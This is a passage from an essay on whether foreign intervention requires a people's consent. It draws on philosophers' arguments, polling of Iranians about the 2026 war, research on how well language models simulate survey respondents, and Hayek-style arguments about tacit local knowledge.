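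Renzo thinks outsiders should first look for something the people said when they were free. Parry illustrates this with a patient who has tattooed a refusal of blood transfusions on his body for religious reasons. The tattoo still seems to bind the doctors after he loses consciousness. A country could similarly use a treaty to name who may intervene, in what circumstances and by what means. It might accept a no-fly zone and rule out air raids, or authorize one neighbor and not another. Renzo's example is the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, in which Cyprus authorized Greece, Turkey and Britain to intervene if necessary to restore the arrangements the treaty set up.

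Cyprus also shows what can go wrong. Weltman (2019), in *Helping Buchanan on Helping the Rebels*, asks whether the president and vice-president who signed for Cyprus represented even the Cypriots of 1960, let alone those alive now. Turkey later invaded and still occupies the north of the island, whose Greek and Turkish communities want very different things. Weltman also quotes Thomas Jefferson, who noted in 1816 that two-thirds of the adults alive when Virginia adopted its constitution forty years earlier had died, and asked what right the survivors had to bind everyone else.

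Renzo replies that people generally regard old constitutions and peace treaties as binding, even though most of the people bound by them had no part in making them. That is true, but countries can usually amend a constitution or withdraw from a treaty. The tattooed patient could have changed his mind at any time before his accident. If Torvia's last free parliament had signed a treaty inviting Lorne to remove any future dictator, nobody now under thirty-eight would have been old enough to vote for that parliament, and nobody could cancel the invitation under the general.

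Most countries have made no such treaty anyway. Renzo then turns to hypothetical consent, or what Torvians would agree to if they could be asked, given their own values, commitments and political traditions. If they are pacifists, or believe as Mill did that a people should win its own freedom, Lorne has a reason to stay out even if no Torvian can currently say so. Renzo uses hypothetical consent to judge whether an intervention would be compatible with what the people care about, and doesn't claim that it has the same moral force as actual consent. He thinks surveys like *People on War* can supply some of the evidence.

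But this requires Lorne to know what Torvians value, and it was trying to learn whether they consent because it couldn't be sure of that. Traditions also rarely support only one answer. Torvian schoolchildren may learn one song about driving out foreigners and another about hanging a tyrant. Weltman warns that privileged people will claim to speak for the nation and reject interventions that most of its people would welcome. Renzo's test also uses people's actual values, not improved ones, so it doesn't avoid the validity problem. Parry's North Koreans, for example, would hypothetically refuse for the same reason they actually refuse.

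Renzo separately considers a case in which the Torvian valleys have secretly agreed to ask for help, but the police have caught every messenger. The valleys have made a decision that Lorne hasn't heard. If Lorne has strong enough evidence of what they decided, after allowing for its own bias, Renzo thinks respect for Torvian self-determination requires it to act. Demanding certainty would again reward regimes for silencing their people. He admits that governments may abuse this reasoning, but replies that they also abuse real invitations, citing the Soviet intervention in Czechoslovakia in 1968 and the American one in Congo in 1964.

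### Intervening in order to ask

Buchanan thinks foreigners may sometimes use force to make it possible to ask a people whether it wants their help. As Parry describes it, Buchanan's plan has two stages. In the first, an intervener needs nobody's permission to impose a ceasefire, separate the two sides and then investigate what the population thinks. In the second, the intervener may go further only if the people explicitly and validly agree.

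Buchanan wants the intervention to come early because the evidence of what people want gets worse as a revolution goes on. Sutton (2015) explains why in *The Potential Benefits of Early, Neutral Intervention in Revolutions*. Everybody would benefit from the general's fall, including those who stay at home, so each Torvian has a reason to let others take the risk. The general strengthens that reason by punishing anyone who joins the rebels, and the rebels respond by punishing anyone who doesn't. After a year of this, a farmer who carries a rifle for the rebels may have joined only to protect his barn. Mill's test is whether people are willing to brave danger for liberty, and it would count this farmer as a volunteer. It would also miss people who long for liberty but don't fight because they have only hunting rifles to use against fighter-bombers. Buchanan thinks that an army which arrived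 before all this could ask people what they want while their answers were still reliable, without choosing a side.

It is hard to see how the first stage could be neutral, though. Buchanan suggests, among other methods, reducing the regime's military strength, which in the Torvian general's case is mostly artillery. To impose a ceasefire he doesn't want, Lorne would have to defeat his army or convince him that it could, so Torvians would already have borne much of the danger before anyone asked whether they accepted it. Parry similarly worries that an intervener who has done enough to make free answers possible may already have achieved everything that justified the intervention. Even then, the answers might not be free. Walzer doubted any election held after an intervention, and a villager questioned by a Lornish pollster while a Lornish tank stands at the end of the street has a new reason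 to hide what he thinks.

Renzo objects to Buchanan's account of self-determination on the ground that people still have a right while they are unable to use it. As Renzo explains, Buchanan distinguishes a people's freedom from outside interference from its ability to govern itself, and thinks the freedom matters mainly because it protects the ability. On this account, if a tyrant has destroyed the ability, interference no longer violates the people's self-determination. Renzo answers with a story about hypnosis, which Weltman retells. A hypnotist takes control of a committed pacifist, and her friend could free her by killing the hypnotist, but she had told the friend that she would not want this. Although she can't decide anything now, the killing would still violate her self-determination. In the same way, if Torvians have a long record of rejecting foreign soldiers, Lorne must not ignore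 that record merely because they cannot express their refusal today.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests replying on Buchanan's behalf that a people under tyranny keeps its right even while it cannot use it, and that measures enabling it to use the right do not violate it. Weltman defends Buchanan by arguing that the story works for one woman with one mind, but that nobody can say with the same confidence what a whole people wanted in the past or would want now. He cites the American government, which badly misjudged how Iraqis would feel about an invasion. This weakens Renzo's argument, but it is an odd way to help Buchanan, because if nobody can tell what Torvians would want, Lorne can't tell whether they would want the first stage of Buchanan's plan.

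According to Renzo, Buchanan would also in some cases allow foreigners to overrule by force a constitution that a newly liberated people had chosen democratically, and to impose a different democratic one, if this were necessary to preserve future self-determination. The people could later replace the imposed government by constitutional means. An intervener that went to war to learn what a people wanted could therefore end up overriding their choice.

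Sutton, who defends Buchanan, tests the proposal on Kosovo. In late 1998, soon after Serbian forces began an offensive against the Kosovo Liberation Army, an Albanian rebel group, NATO tried to impose a ceasefire. This was much like Buchanan's first stage, but the ceasefire failed. NATO then demanded that both sides accept its plan for Kosovo's autonomy, and when Serbia refused, it bombed Serbian targets from high altitude for eleven weeks. Sutton puts the dead at 2,500 before the intervention and about 10,000 by the end of the bombing, most of them Albanian civilians murdered by Serbs. NATO never reached the stage of asking the population what it wanted. Sutton concludes that Buchanan's plan would work only if interveners were willing to risk their own soldiers on the ground for as long as it took to maintain the ceasefire. Few governments are likely to take that risk just to survey a population.

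### Iran in 2026

Protests began across Iran on December 28, 2025, and the government responded with mass killings and arrests. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a bombing campaign that killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei (*The case for American-Israeli intervention in Iran*, The Spectator Australia, 2026). The war lasted thirty-nine days. By late June the United States had signed an agreement with the Islamic Republic, which was still in power.

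Pattison (2026), in *The Ethics of Intervention in Iran*, collects some of the claims that supporters of the attack made about what Iranians wanted or deserved. President Trump told Iranians that "the hour of your freedom is at hand" and that their government would be theirs to take. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last Shah, called the attack a humanitarian intervention. In January the Iranian writer Hamidreza Zarifinia had argued that intervention was a moral duty. *The Spectator Australia* also argued that the West had a duty to support Iranians in their fight for basic rights.

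Surveys taken before the war did not show whether Iranians agreed. In September, GAMAAN (2025), a Dutch-registered foundation that polls Iranians online, asked what would most effectively bring about change. Civil protest came first with 31 percent, while 18 percent chose "foreign pressure and intervention". But people who thought intervention would work may not have wanted it. At about the same time, CISSM (2026), a research center at the University of Maryland, found signs that Iranians had rallied behind their country after the twelve-day war with Israel and the United States the previous June, including very positive views of some aspects of the government's performance. GAMAAN found that support for overthrowing the Islamic Republic had risen by six points in a year. Both could be right, since people can admire their country's air defenses and still want to overthrow its government,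 but a cabinet could have quoted whichever survey it preferred.

The best evidence came after the war. *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War*, by GAMAAN's director, Maleki (2026), reports a survey of 31,450 people inside Iran, conducted from June 20 to 27. Asked whether the war had changed their view of foreign military intervention, 38.2 percent said they had supported it before and still did, and 26.7 percent said they had opposed it throughout. Another 8 percent had moved from support to opposition, and 4.3 percent from opposition to support. These figures add up as follows.

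| View of foreign military intervention | Before the war, as people recalled it in June | After the war |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 46.2% | 42.5% |
| Oppose | 31.0% | 34.7% |
| Don't know or prefer not to say | 22.8% | 22.8% |

Supporters outnumber opponents, but whether they are a majority depends on the views of the people who gave no answer. Support after the war would be 42.5 percent if all of them opposed intervention and 65.3 percent if all of them favored it. The communication problem therefore remains even in an anonymous survey taken after the bombing had stopped.

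The survey also shows how far wrong an outsider could go by inferring consent to intervention from hatred of the regime. About 80 percent of respondents condemned its treatment of the protesters, and about 70 percent wanted the Islamic Republic overthrown or replaced through some other kind of transition. Walzer would probably have to accept that such a government no longer fits its people, but far fewer respondents wanted a foreign army to intervene.

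These percentages may be off by more than the three points Maleki allows. GAMAAN found nearly all its respondents through Psiphon, a tool for getting around internet censorship. Before adjustment, 77 percent of them were men and 68 percent had been to university, compared with 52 and 26 percent of literate Iranians aged fifteen and over. GAMAAN then gave more weight to answers from women, less educated people and other underrepresented groups. This correction works if the rural women who use Psiphon think like those who don't. Maleki cites figures implying that about 70 percent of Iranians use some tool of this kind, but those who do may still be more hostile to the government than those who don't.

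In GAMAAN's survey, 22 percent called religion very important in their lives, whereas 69 percent said so in face-to-face interviews for the World Values Survey in 2020. The two surveys roughly agree on the importance of family, friends and work. Maleki points out that religion is a sensitive subject in Iran, so people may have felt safer telling the truth online. GAMAAN may instead reach too few religious Iranians, in which case it probably also overstates support for intervention. A list experiment in face-to-face interviews could help show how many people only pretend to be devout.

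Partisans can also interpret a divided survey result to suit their views. About 40 percent of Iranians in the survey saw the war as a humanitarian intervention, while 48 percent rejected that description. The American Foreign Policy Council, a think tank in Washington, cited the 40 percent and concluded that ordinary Iranians still hope the West will free them.

Pahlavi had a better claim than most exiles to speak for people at home. Nearly half of the respondents viewed him favorably in June, and 55 percent of those who had joined the January protests said that his call was one of their reasons. But 35 percent viewed him unfavorably, and those who liked him did not necessarily agree with him about bombing. Iranians were divided, and an intervener who relied on him to learn what they wanted would have heard from only one side.

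Even a perfect poll in February would have asked Iranians about a war whose course nobody yet knew. Those who hoped that foreign bombs would bring down the regime instead got an agreement with it, and 81 percent of those who favored regime change thought the agreement did not serve the Iranian people. Some of the 8 percent who turned against intervention may have agreed to a different war from the one they got. Rocheleau seems right here that people must judge the plan for an intervention rather than the idea of one. Consulting Iranians as the plan changed would have been very hard, because the country's internet was shut down for a total of 88 days during the protests and the war.

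Nearly all the objections to the war in Pattison and in Dorf on Law's *Humanitarian Intervention* would stand even if every Iranian had asked for it. Pattison hardly mentions consent, although Parry lists him among the philosophers who require it. He says that after the killings in the winter, the case for a humanitarian intervention was "not obviously implausible". He objects that the attackers had not exhausted diplomacy, did not seek approval from the UN Security Council and had no clear plan for replacing the regime. He also infers from their actions that their intentions were not humanitarian, citing reports that a strike hit an elementary school and killed 165 people, most of them girls between seven and twelve. Iranians' wishes matter to his argument only where he doubts that Pahlavi had enough support to govern. *Humanitarian Intervention* reaches a similar verdict for different reasons.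 It accepts that a war with selfish motives could be justified if it did enough good, but calls the idea that unarmed Iranians would rise up and overwhelm what was left of the regime "fantastical".

### Whose answer counts?

Even if the June figures are exactly right, they do not show whether Iranians consented, because the consent requirement includes no rule for combining millions of answers into one. Renzo would leave out anyone responsible for the regime's crimes, including people who could have protested with little sacrifice but kept quiet because they profited. He would also disregard opposition based on trivial reasons, so pollsters would have to ask people why they answered as they did. These exclusions might not change the result much in Iran. About 9 percent of respondents identified with the principles of the Islamic Revolution and the Supreme Leader. If all of them opposed intervention,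 excluding them would raise support from 42.5 percent to about 47 percent.

Others doubt that a majority should decide. In an example that Parry adapts, a kidnapper is torturing five members of a religious group. Four are pacifists who refuse rescue, but the fifth wants it. Most people think a passing sniper may shoot the kidnapper, since four people's principles should not condemn the fifth to torture. The philosopher Helen Frowe concludes from such cases that consent should not be a separate condition for intervention. On this view, the June survey would not have mattered, because somebody in any real population will want rescue.

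Parry changes the example by giving the rescuer a grenade, which might also injure an innocent bystander. Now the refusals matter, because the benefit to one willing victim may not be enough to justify the risk to the bystander. If the bystander accepts the danger, the rescue becomes easier to justify. On this account, an intervener needs to know who would benefit, who would be in danger and what each of them thinks, which is far more than the percentage of the nation in favour. The American and Israeli attacks killed several thousand Iranian civilians, according to the University of Maryland, and nobody knows how many of them had been willing to take that risk.

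## How well can present AI systems predict what a population thinks?

The general's police interfere with every way of asking Torvians what they want, so Lorne's cabinet might be tempted to have an AI system predict their answers instead. Silicon sampling uses a language model to simulate survey respondents' answers. Researchers test it on populations that pollsters have already surveyed, because they need real answers to check the simulated ones against.

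A typical test starts with a real survey. The researcher turns one respondent's details into a short profile, for instance of a 52-year-old married woman in a Finnish town. The model receives the profile and one of the survey's questions, such as how much she trusts the police on a scale from 0 to 10, and returns a number. After repeating this for thousands of respondents, the researcher compares the simulated answers with the real ones.

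The simulation can match a country's average answer without correctly predicting individual answers. Suppose one Finn rated the police 9 and another rated them 3. A model that answers 6 for both gets the average exactly right but doesn't distinguish between the two people.

### What a country's name does

In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) ran this kind of test on the European Social Survey, using 42 questions and 685 respondents from each of 30 countries. Wang tested a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen and an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama, both very small and fairly old by the standards of late 2026.

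For each question, Wang measured the correlation between the simulated and the real country averages. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean none. When the profile gave only a person's sex, age and year of birth, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. The median was just as high with the country's name and no personal details, and slightly lower, at 0.44, with a full profile of twenty details, including education, income and politics.

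The models failed almost completely to predict individuals' answers. Within a country, the median correlation between simulated and real answers never rose above 0.028 in the main tests. A simple statistical formula using five demographic facts reached 0.21, so the profiles contained useful information that the models did not use.

The models also ranked the countries backwards on eleven questions, including whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On ten of these, the scale was reversed, so that a low number meant strong agreement, and the prompt left this out. Wang fixed most of the problem by labeling the ends of the scale in words. The error is easy to fix for someone who can compare the rankings with real answers, but Lorne's cabinet has no Torvian survey to check against and might never notice it.

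Wang then predicted each country's average without AI, using the real averages of its neighbors. This method ranked the countries about as well as the model did when given only the country's name. It was much better at estimating the averages, with a typical error of about 6 percent of the scale, compared with 18 percent for the model with full profiles, and it was more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions.

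### Reputation or knowledge?

Even when a model gets a national average right, it may only be repeating the country's reputation. Many people who have never met a Finn could guess that Finns trust their police more than Bulgarians do, because newspapers and travel books often say so. Wang cites research on national character which found that people largely agree about what each nation is like, but that their descriptions don't match the personality traits psychologists measure there. A model trained on what people write could pick up the same opinions.

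Some of Wang's results fit this explanation. The model did best on trust in institutions and on happiness, which people often discuss when they compare countries. It also made the countries too similar and rated each one too high on average, whereas a model with real knowledge should have got the levels and differences roughly right. But a small model may just handle numbers poorly, and Wang accepts that none of the experiments can separate knowledge from stereotype.

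For most purposes the difference doesn't matter as long as the reputation is accurate, but it would matter in Torvia. Suppose foreigners believe that Torvians revere the council of elders, and that this belief comes from brochures the ministry printed for tourists. A model that had learned this belief would predict that the council has wide support, and Lorne's cabinet would in effect be getting the general's answer.

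A larger study had more encouraging results. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, tested four models on survey results from 125 countries. Worldwide, 69 percent of people said they would give 1 percent of their income to fight climate change, but people guessed that only 43 percent of their compatriots would. The models had to predict this guess for each country, not people's own views. The best model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was off by about 5 percentage points on average.

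That figure depends on a prompt that included the share of people in the country who had said they were willing to pay, taken from the same survey. When the prompt gave only the country's name, the error rose to 7.6 points. An ordinary regression using the same facts did about as well as Claude, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by nearly 15 points. All four models tested were small or are now outdated. Their errors were larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet access, probably because people there have written less of the text that models learn from.

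### The newest models

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested sixteen models, including some of the strongest available in November 2026. They measured accuracy by the number of randomly chosen people one would have to interview to do equally well. On 961 questions from older surveys, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, was as accurate as a poll of 23 people. If 60 percent of a population holds some view, a poll of that size will typically miss that figure by about 10 points.

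The older results may overstate the models' ability, because the published answers could have been in their training data. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 people on one famous American survey, far more than on any other. Bang and colleagues therefore added 250 questions from polls taken after the models' training had ended. The best model was worth 49 people on these questions, but most of the questions came from the United States and Western Europe, where every model does better.

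| Survey | Small open model (OLMo-3-7B) | Best model (Claude Fable 5.2) | Best model's typical error when 60% hold a view |
|---|---|---|---|
| New polls, mostly American and Western European | 7 people | 49 people | 7 points |
| European Social Survey | 9 people | 45 people | 7 points |
| Afrobarometer | 5 people | 17 people | 12 points |
| Latinobarómetro | 5 people | 17 people | 12 points |

Better models are more accurate everywhere, but the gain is larger in some regions than in others. On the European survey, matching the best model's accuracy would take a poll of five times as many people as matching the small model's. On the African and Latin American surveys, it would take a little over three times as many. If a Lornish official telephoned seventeen random Torvians and just over half favored an invasion, that would not be a mandate. The cabinet should be just as wary of an equally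 accurate AI prediction, even if it comes in a long and confidently worded report.

The averages also hide a few very large errors. On a typical question the best model did as well as a poll of 59 people, but the worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of the model's total squared error. Lorne has only one question that matters, and it couldn't be sure that question wasn't in the worst tenth.

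Consulting several models would hardly help, because they tend to make the same errors. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93 percent of the time. All sixteen models together were as informative as asking 25 people, barely more than the best model alone. Their agreement, like that of the exiles who all read the same newsletter, should do little to raise the cabinet's confidence.

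One of Wang's results, which came from two small models, probably does not extend to the best current ones. Bang and colleagues found that another population's real answer to the same question was as informative as asking about 10 people from the population being predicted. This beat all five open models they tested, but Claude Fable 5.2 was as informative as asking more than twice that many people. The comparison with Wang is not exact, because Wang averaged the answers of several neighbors.

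Newer models can also predict, with some accuracy, how groups within a country differ from the national average. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, gave Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 the national result for each question and asked how particular groups differed from it. The models got the direction of the difference right about 79 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a statistical model based on each group's usual difference from the national figure. Imam founded a company that sells a rival model, which scored 84 percent, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how well Claude did. Lorne might use a similar tool to learn that young Torvians dislike the general more than old ones do, but the tool would need the national figure first.

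### Making everyone agree

Developers first train a language model to continue enormous amounts of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) examines how post-training affects the opinions a model simulates, using six questions from the World Values Survey in twelve countries.

Ziaei compared the variation in simulated answers with the variation in real ones. Before post-training, the answers from Llama 3.1, a model with 70 billion parameters, varied about 22 percent more than the real ones, in both Western and other countries. The first step of post-training cut the variation to 59 percent of the real amount overall, with 81 percent in the five Western countries but only 43 percent in the other seven. Accuracy in predicting individual answers rose by less than one percentage point.

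Further training on survey answers made the model more accurate but again reduced the variation in its answers. The most accurate version predicted 58 percent of answers correctly. It kept between 70 and 87 percent of the real variation in each Western country, and 11 percent in Nigeria. Some narrowing is expected, because the best guess at a stranger's answer from a short profile is a typical one. But Ziaei estimates that an ideal guesser would have kept about 31 percent on average, and the model kept less than that in Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya.

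One of the questions was whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents in the eleven countries where pollsters had asked the question, as did GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The real average in Kenya was 3.44. The models seem to have learned which answer is proper and given it for everyone.

This error is especially dangerous for an intervener because it makes foreigners look as if they already share the intervener's values. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result, in which a model asked to answer as a typical human being gave answers resembling those of Catholic Europe. Naming a country moved the answers toward that country's real values, but not far enough. Lorne's ministers could ask an AI what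 Torvians value and get back something close to their own opinions. Mill complained that people who interfere with others consult only their own tastes, and these ministers would be doing so while believing they had consulted the Torvians.

When a model's answers vary less than people's opinions do, minority views also disappear. Luban called the unified nation a myth, but a model that gives everybody the most common answer would show one. If 60 percent of Torvians would welcome the army and 40 percent would hate it, the model would show all of them in favor of invasion.

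The models in Ziaei's study are not the newest. They include GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which also lost more variation outside the West. Later models may do better, but Bang and colleagues' results for Africa and Latin America suggest that the geographical gap, at least, has not closed.

### Attempts at repair

Ziaei tried sending one question in twenty to a second, less specialized model. This raised the variation kept for Nigeria from 13 to 36 percent on the questions set aside for the test, which is still poor. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) argues for using models without post-training to generate text that resembles real people's.

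A simpler remedy is to ask a model what percentage of a group would choose each answer, instead of having it role-play people one at a time. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026), this came closer to the real distribution than repeated role-play in 77 percent of 1,680 comparisons. The study covered only Americans and one small, old model, GPT-4o-mini. But Bang and colleagues also asked most of their models for percentages, and found that simulating a panel of sixteen separate people brought no consistent benefit.

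Abels and colleagues turned real respondents' answers to questions about values, such as religion and authority, into written descriptions, and had models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash answer other questions from these. Errors fell in most countries, with the largest drops in places that models usually predict badly, such as Ghana. An adjustment fitted to real survey answers then brought the variation in the models' answers close to the human level. The method may not predict individuals' answers accurately, and it works only where someone has already surveyed people's values.

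Published national scores are easier to obtain than individual answers, but they may not be enough to predict what a population thinks. In *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors*, Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra (2026) trained a small model to reflect whether each of sixteen countries scored high or low on traits such as trust and patience. The differences in trust carried over to new questions. The study did not resolve whether the model's answers agreed with those of real people in those countries.

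### Asking people first

The best predictions of individuals come from a study that first interviewed them. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they have since revised using Claude Opus 5.5, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer ask 1,052 American adults about their childhoods, families, work and political views for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, and answered the same questions again two weeks later. The researchers then asked the model to predict each person's answers to survey questions it had not seen that person answer.

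| What the prediction used | Share of answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer in the sample, with no AI | 59.3% |
| Age, sex and other demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The person's survey answers | 69.3% |
| The person's interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic facts were almost useless even to a strong recent model, so Wang's negative result about individuals is not due entirely to the use of small models. Interviews and survey answers helped a lot, and the resulting 72.8 percent accuracy is impressive given that people changed about a fifth of their own answers within two weeks. A smaller model that Park and colleagues trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2 percent.

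The interviews did not help to predict what people would do with real money, such as how much they would share with a stranger. They also reduced most of the distortions, such as too little variation between people, by only about half. Lorne needs to know whether Torvians would hide a Lornish soldier or report him to the general's police, and such conduct may be harder to predict than their opinions.

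Park's method also requires candid interviews, which the general prevents. An American can tell an AI interviewer about an arrest in the family without expecting consequences, but a Torvian who did so might cause another arrest. Lorne would therefore face the communication problem that Parry described even before it could build good simulations of Torvians, because it would first have to question them safely.

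Lorne might avoid asking the most dangerous question by asking about harmless matters and letting the model infer the rest. Bang and colleagues found some support for this idea. When they showed Claude Fable 5.2 the real results for about half the questions in an American poll, its predictions for the other half went from being as accurate as a poll of 31 people to being as accurate as a poll of about 50. Results from other pollsters in the same week hardly helped.

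But the inference may be weakest where Lorne needs it most. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three medium-sized open models a Taiwanese person's answers to 28 political questions and asked them to predict the same person's answers to 14 others. The best model was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for always guessing the most common answer. A conventional statistical model trained on other Taiwanese people's answers reached 58 percent. On where Taiwan should stand between independence and unification with China, the language models averaged 23 percent, while the statistical model reached 56 percent.

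That question is the closest of the set to self-determination. The models had useful clues, since they were given each person's answers about national identity and about how quickly Taiwan should move toward either outcome. Ku and colleagues think the eleven-point scale was hard to predict, and that the models' safety training may have made them cautious on a sensitive subject. The statistical model used the same scale, but it was trained on about 960 real answers to that question, and nobody can collect the corresponding answers in Torvia.

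### What better models and data could change

Several of these weaknesses look temporary. Labeling a scale properly is easy, and larger models already do much better than the smallest ones. Better training might preserve more disagreement. The models in Bang and colleagues' study could not search the web, and a model with web access might find local reporting they missed. More surveys in African and Latin American countries would probably help, since the methods that most improved predictions for poorly represented countries relied on real answers from people there.

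Dictatorships are a harder case, and none of these studies separated the effect of repression from that of poverty or isolation. Ziaei's figures show no simple pattern. The predictions for China kept more of the population's real variation than those for any of the other six non-Western countries, perhaps because Chinese people produce so much text despite the censorship. Torvia is small and has one legal newspaper, so a model of any size would have to learn about it mainly from the ministry, the general's judges and the exiles, whose accounts may not be honest.

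Repression also makes a model's accuracy hard to measure, because researchers check its predictions against what people tell pollsters. The list experiments in China suggested that many people who tell pollsters they support the Communist Party do not. A model that perfectly predicted answers to direct questions could therefore overstate the party's real support by 20 points or more. Researchers could reduce this problem by training and testing models on list experiments, but someone would first have to run those experiments in the country.

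For now, a model is more useful to Lorne as a supplement to interviews than as a replacement for them. Bang and colleagues show that, with the right weighting, adding a model as informative as a poll of 17 people is like interviewing about 17 more people. If Lorne could safely interview 50 randomly chosen Torvians who spoke honestly, adding such a model would make the result about as accurate as a poll of 67. With a thousand interviews, the model would make almost no difference. Either way, Lorne would learn what Torvians say now, which may differ from what they would say once fighting began. Even a good prediction of their answer might not count as their consent.

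## Are there facts about a people that no observer could know in advance?

Better models and more surveys may remove much of outsiders' ignorance, but some writers think part of it would always remain. They argue that a people's way of life depends on skills nobody can write down, that its decisions don't exist until it has made them, and that a forecast of what it will do can change what it does. If any of these arguments is right, Lorne's cabinet would remain partly ignorant even with a much better adviser.

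### Knowledge that nobody has written down

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central economic planning. He accepted that a committee of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he thought an economy depends just as much on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living by knowing which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty. Almost everyone knows something of this kind that nobody else does, and others benefit from it only if that person makes the decisions that depend on it or helps to make them.

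The shipper can't send this knowledge to the capital in a report. Officials compiling statistics have to ignore small differences of place and quality, which may be what matters for a particular decision. The circumstances also change from day to day. Planners must therefore leave many decisions to the "man on the spot", who learns what he needs to know about the rest of the economy from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people everywhere use less of it without knowing why it is scarce.

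Torvian politics may depend on similar knowledge. Lorne's files record that each of the eleven families has one seat on the council. A clerk in the council building knows that the miller's family always speaks last, so it can settle a quarrel without seeming to take sides, and that the old miller is ill this winter.

The political scientist James C. Scott described such practical skill in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). A captain who has crossed an ocean hands the ship over to a local pilot, who knows the currents and sandbanks of a single harbor. Parisian taxi drivers sometimes protest by obeying every traffic regulation, which stops traffic because ordinary driving relies on much that the regulations leave out. Both examples involve tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully state. Scott blamed the neglect of this knowledge for the failure of several large state projects, including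 Tanzania's attempt to move its farmers into planned villages. If the Torvian constitution also relies on tacit knowledge, Lornish lawyers could improve every written rule and still leave the country ungovernable.

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor raised a different worry in his essay *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971). He argued that what people are doing depends on the meanings they share, which a record of their behavior and individual opinions can miss. One of his examples is a traditional Japanese village that makes decisions by consensus. An outsider might describe its discussions as bargaining, but bargaining requires separate parties with their own interests, and if such parties formed, the villagers would think their consensus had collapsed. A Lornish pollster who asks thousands of Torvians whether they "support" the council may similarly get honest answers to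 a question that makes little sense in Torvia.

These arguments show that local knowledge is hard to put in a report, but not that foreigners can never acquire it. Harbor pilots learn by working in the harbor, and Torvian children have to learn why the miller's family speaks last. Taylor himself thought outsiders could come to understand another society by comparing its practices with their own, and that they need not accept its members' account of themselves. An invading army has little time for this, but a system that had operated in Torvian telephones and council rooms for ten years might learn as much as the clerk.

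### Could AI acquire local knowledge?

Economists disagree about whether AI weakens Hayek's argument. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, think powerful AI would weaken it in two ways. It can turn tacit knowledge into data that a company can copy and move, and it lets a central office process much more data at once. In their model, a local manager should control the shop as long as only she can hold the local knowledge. Once headquarters can hold it too, central control becomes more efficient if coordinating the shops brings large enough gains. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now learn this from its sales data.

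*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can work out from experts' behavior what the experts know but struggle to explain, and can help teach it to novices. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that the models can also have tacit knowledge, meaning rules that shape their behavior without being stated anywhere inside them. If so, a model that watched enough council meetings might learn the miller's role even though no Torvian had ever described it.

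Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, takes the opposite view. He thinks AI is good at gathering information that somebody already has, but that some knowledge comes into existence only when people act. A Torvian shopkeeper may not know what she would accept for her last sack of flour until a customer is standing in front of her with money. No system can collect that knowledge beforehand, however many sensors it has. Davidson also treated general AI as largely science fiction, which looks dated less than three years later, but his point doesn't depend on how capable the AI is.

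Simulations haven't settled the dispute. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) uses a computer simulation to compare central and dispersed planning, but its planners do not yet have to discover scattered knowledge, the difficulty Hayek cared about.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI does worse in rare situations, for which it has few examples, and that people may still be better at reading a face or a tone of voice. They expect these gaps to narrow. The gap in rare situations will probably last longer in politics than in retailing, because a chain of shops sells ice cream millions of times a year, while Torvia has remade its institutions perhaps twice in living memory. Examples from other countries would help only as far as those countries resemble Torvia.

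AI could also make local people better informed about the wider world. Replying to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb points out that headquarters also has tacit knowledge, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains. A restaurant owner with a powerful AI might no longer need the franchise. Similarly, Torvian dissidents with the same AI as Lorne's cabinet might no longer need Lorne's advice on running an election or a treasury, though they would still lack Lorne's artillery.

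Insiders may also not recognize the importance of what they know. In *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, Gogoll (2026) studies software companies, where one developer may know that the system keeps deleted data for another seventy-two hours. The developer sees a technical compromise, and a manager who would see a threat to privacy never hears about it. Gogoll argues that prices bring scattered knowledge together in markets, but nothing comparable does so for ethically important knowledge. In Torvia, the cook at each prison knows how many meals go out every night, but no cook has the national total, and most have probably never thought of the meals as evidence about the general. A machine that read all the kitchens' orders could calculate the number of prisoners before any ordinary Torvian knew it.

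Tacit and scattered knowledge therefore looks like a serious practical obstacle, but one that a good enough observer could overcome. Davidson's shopkeeper is a harder case, because there is nothing yet for the observer to find.

### Decisions that nobody has made yet

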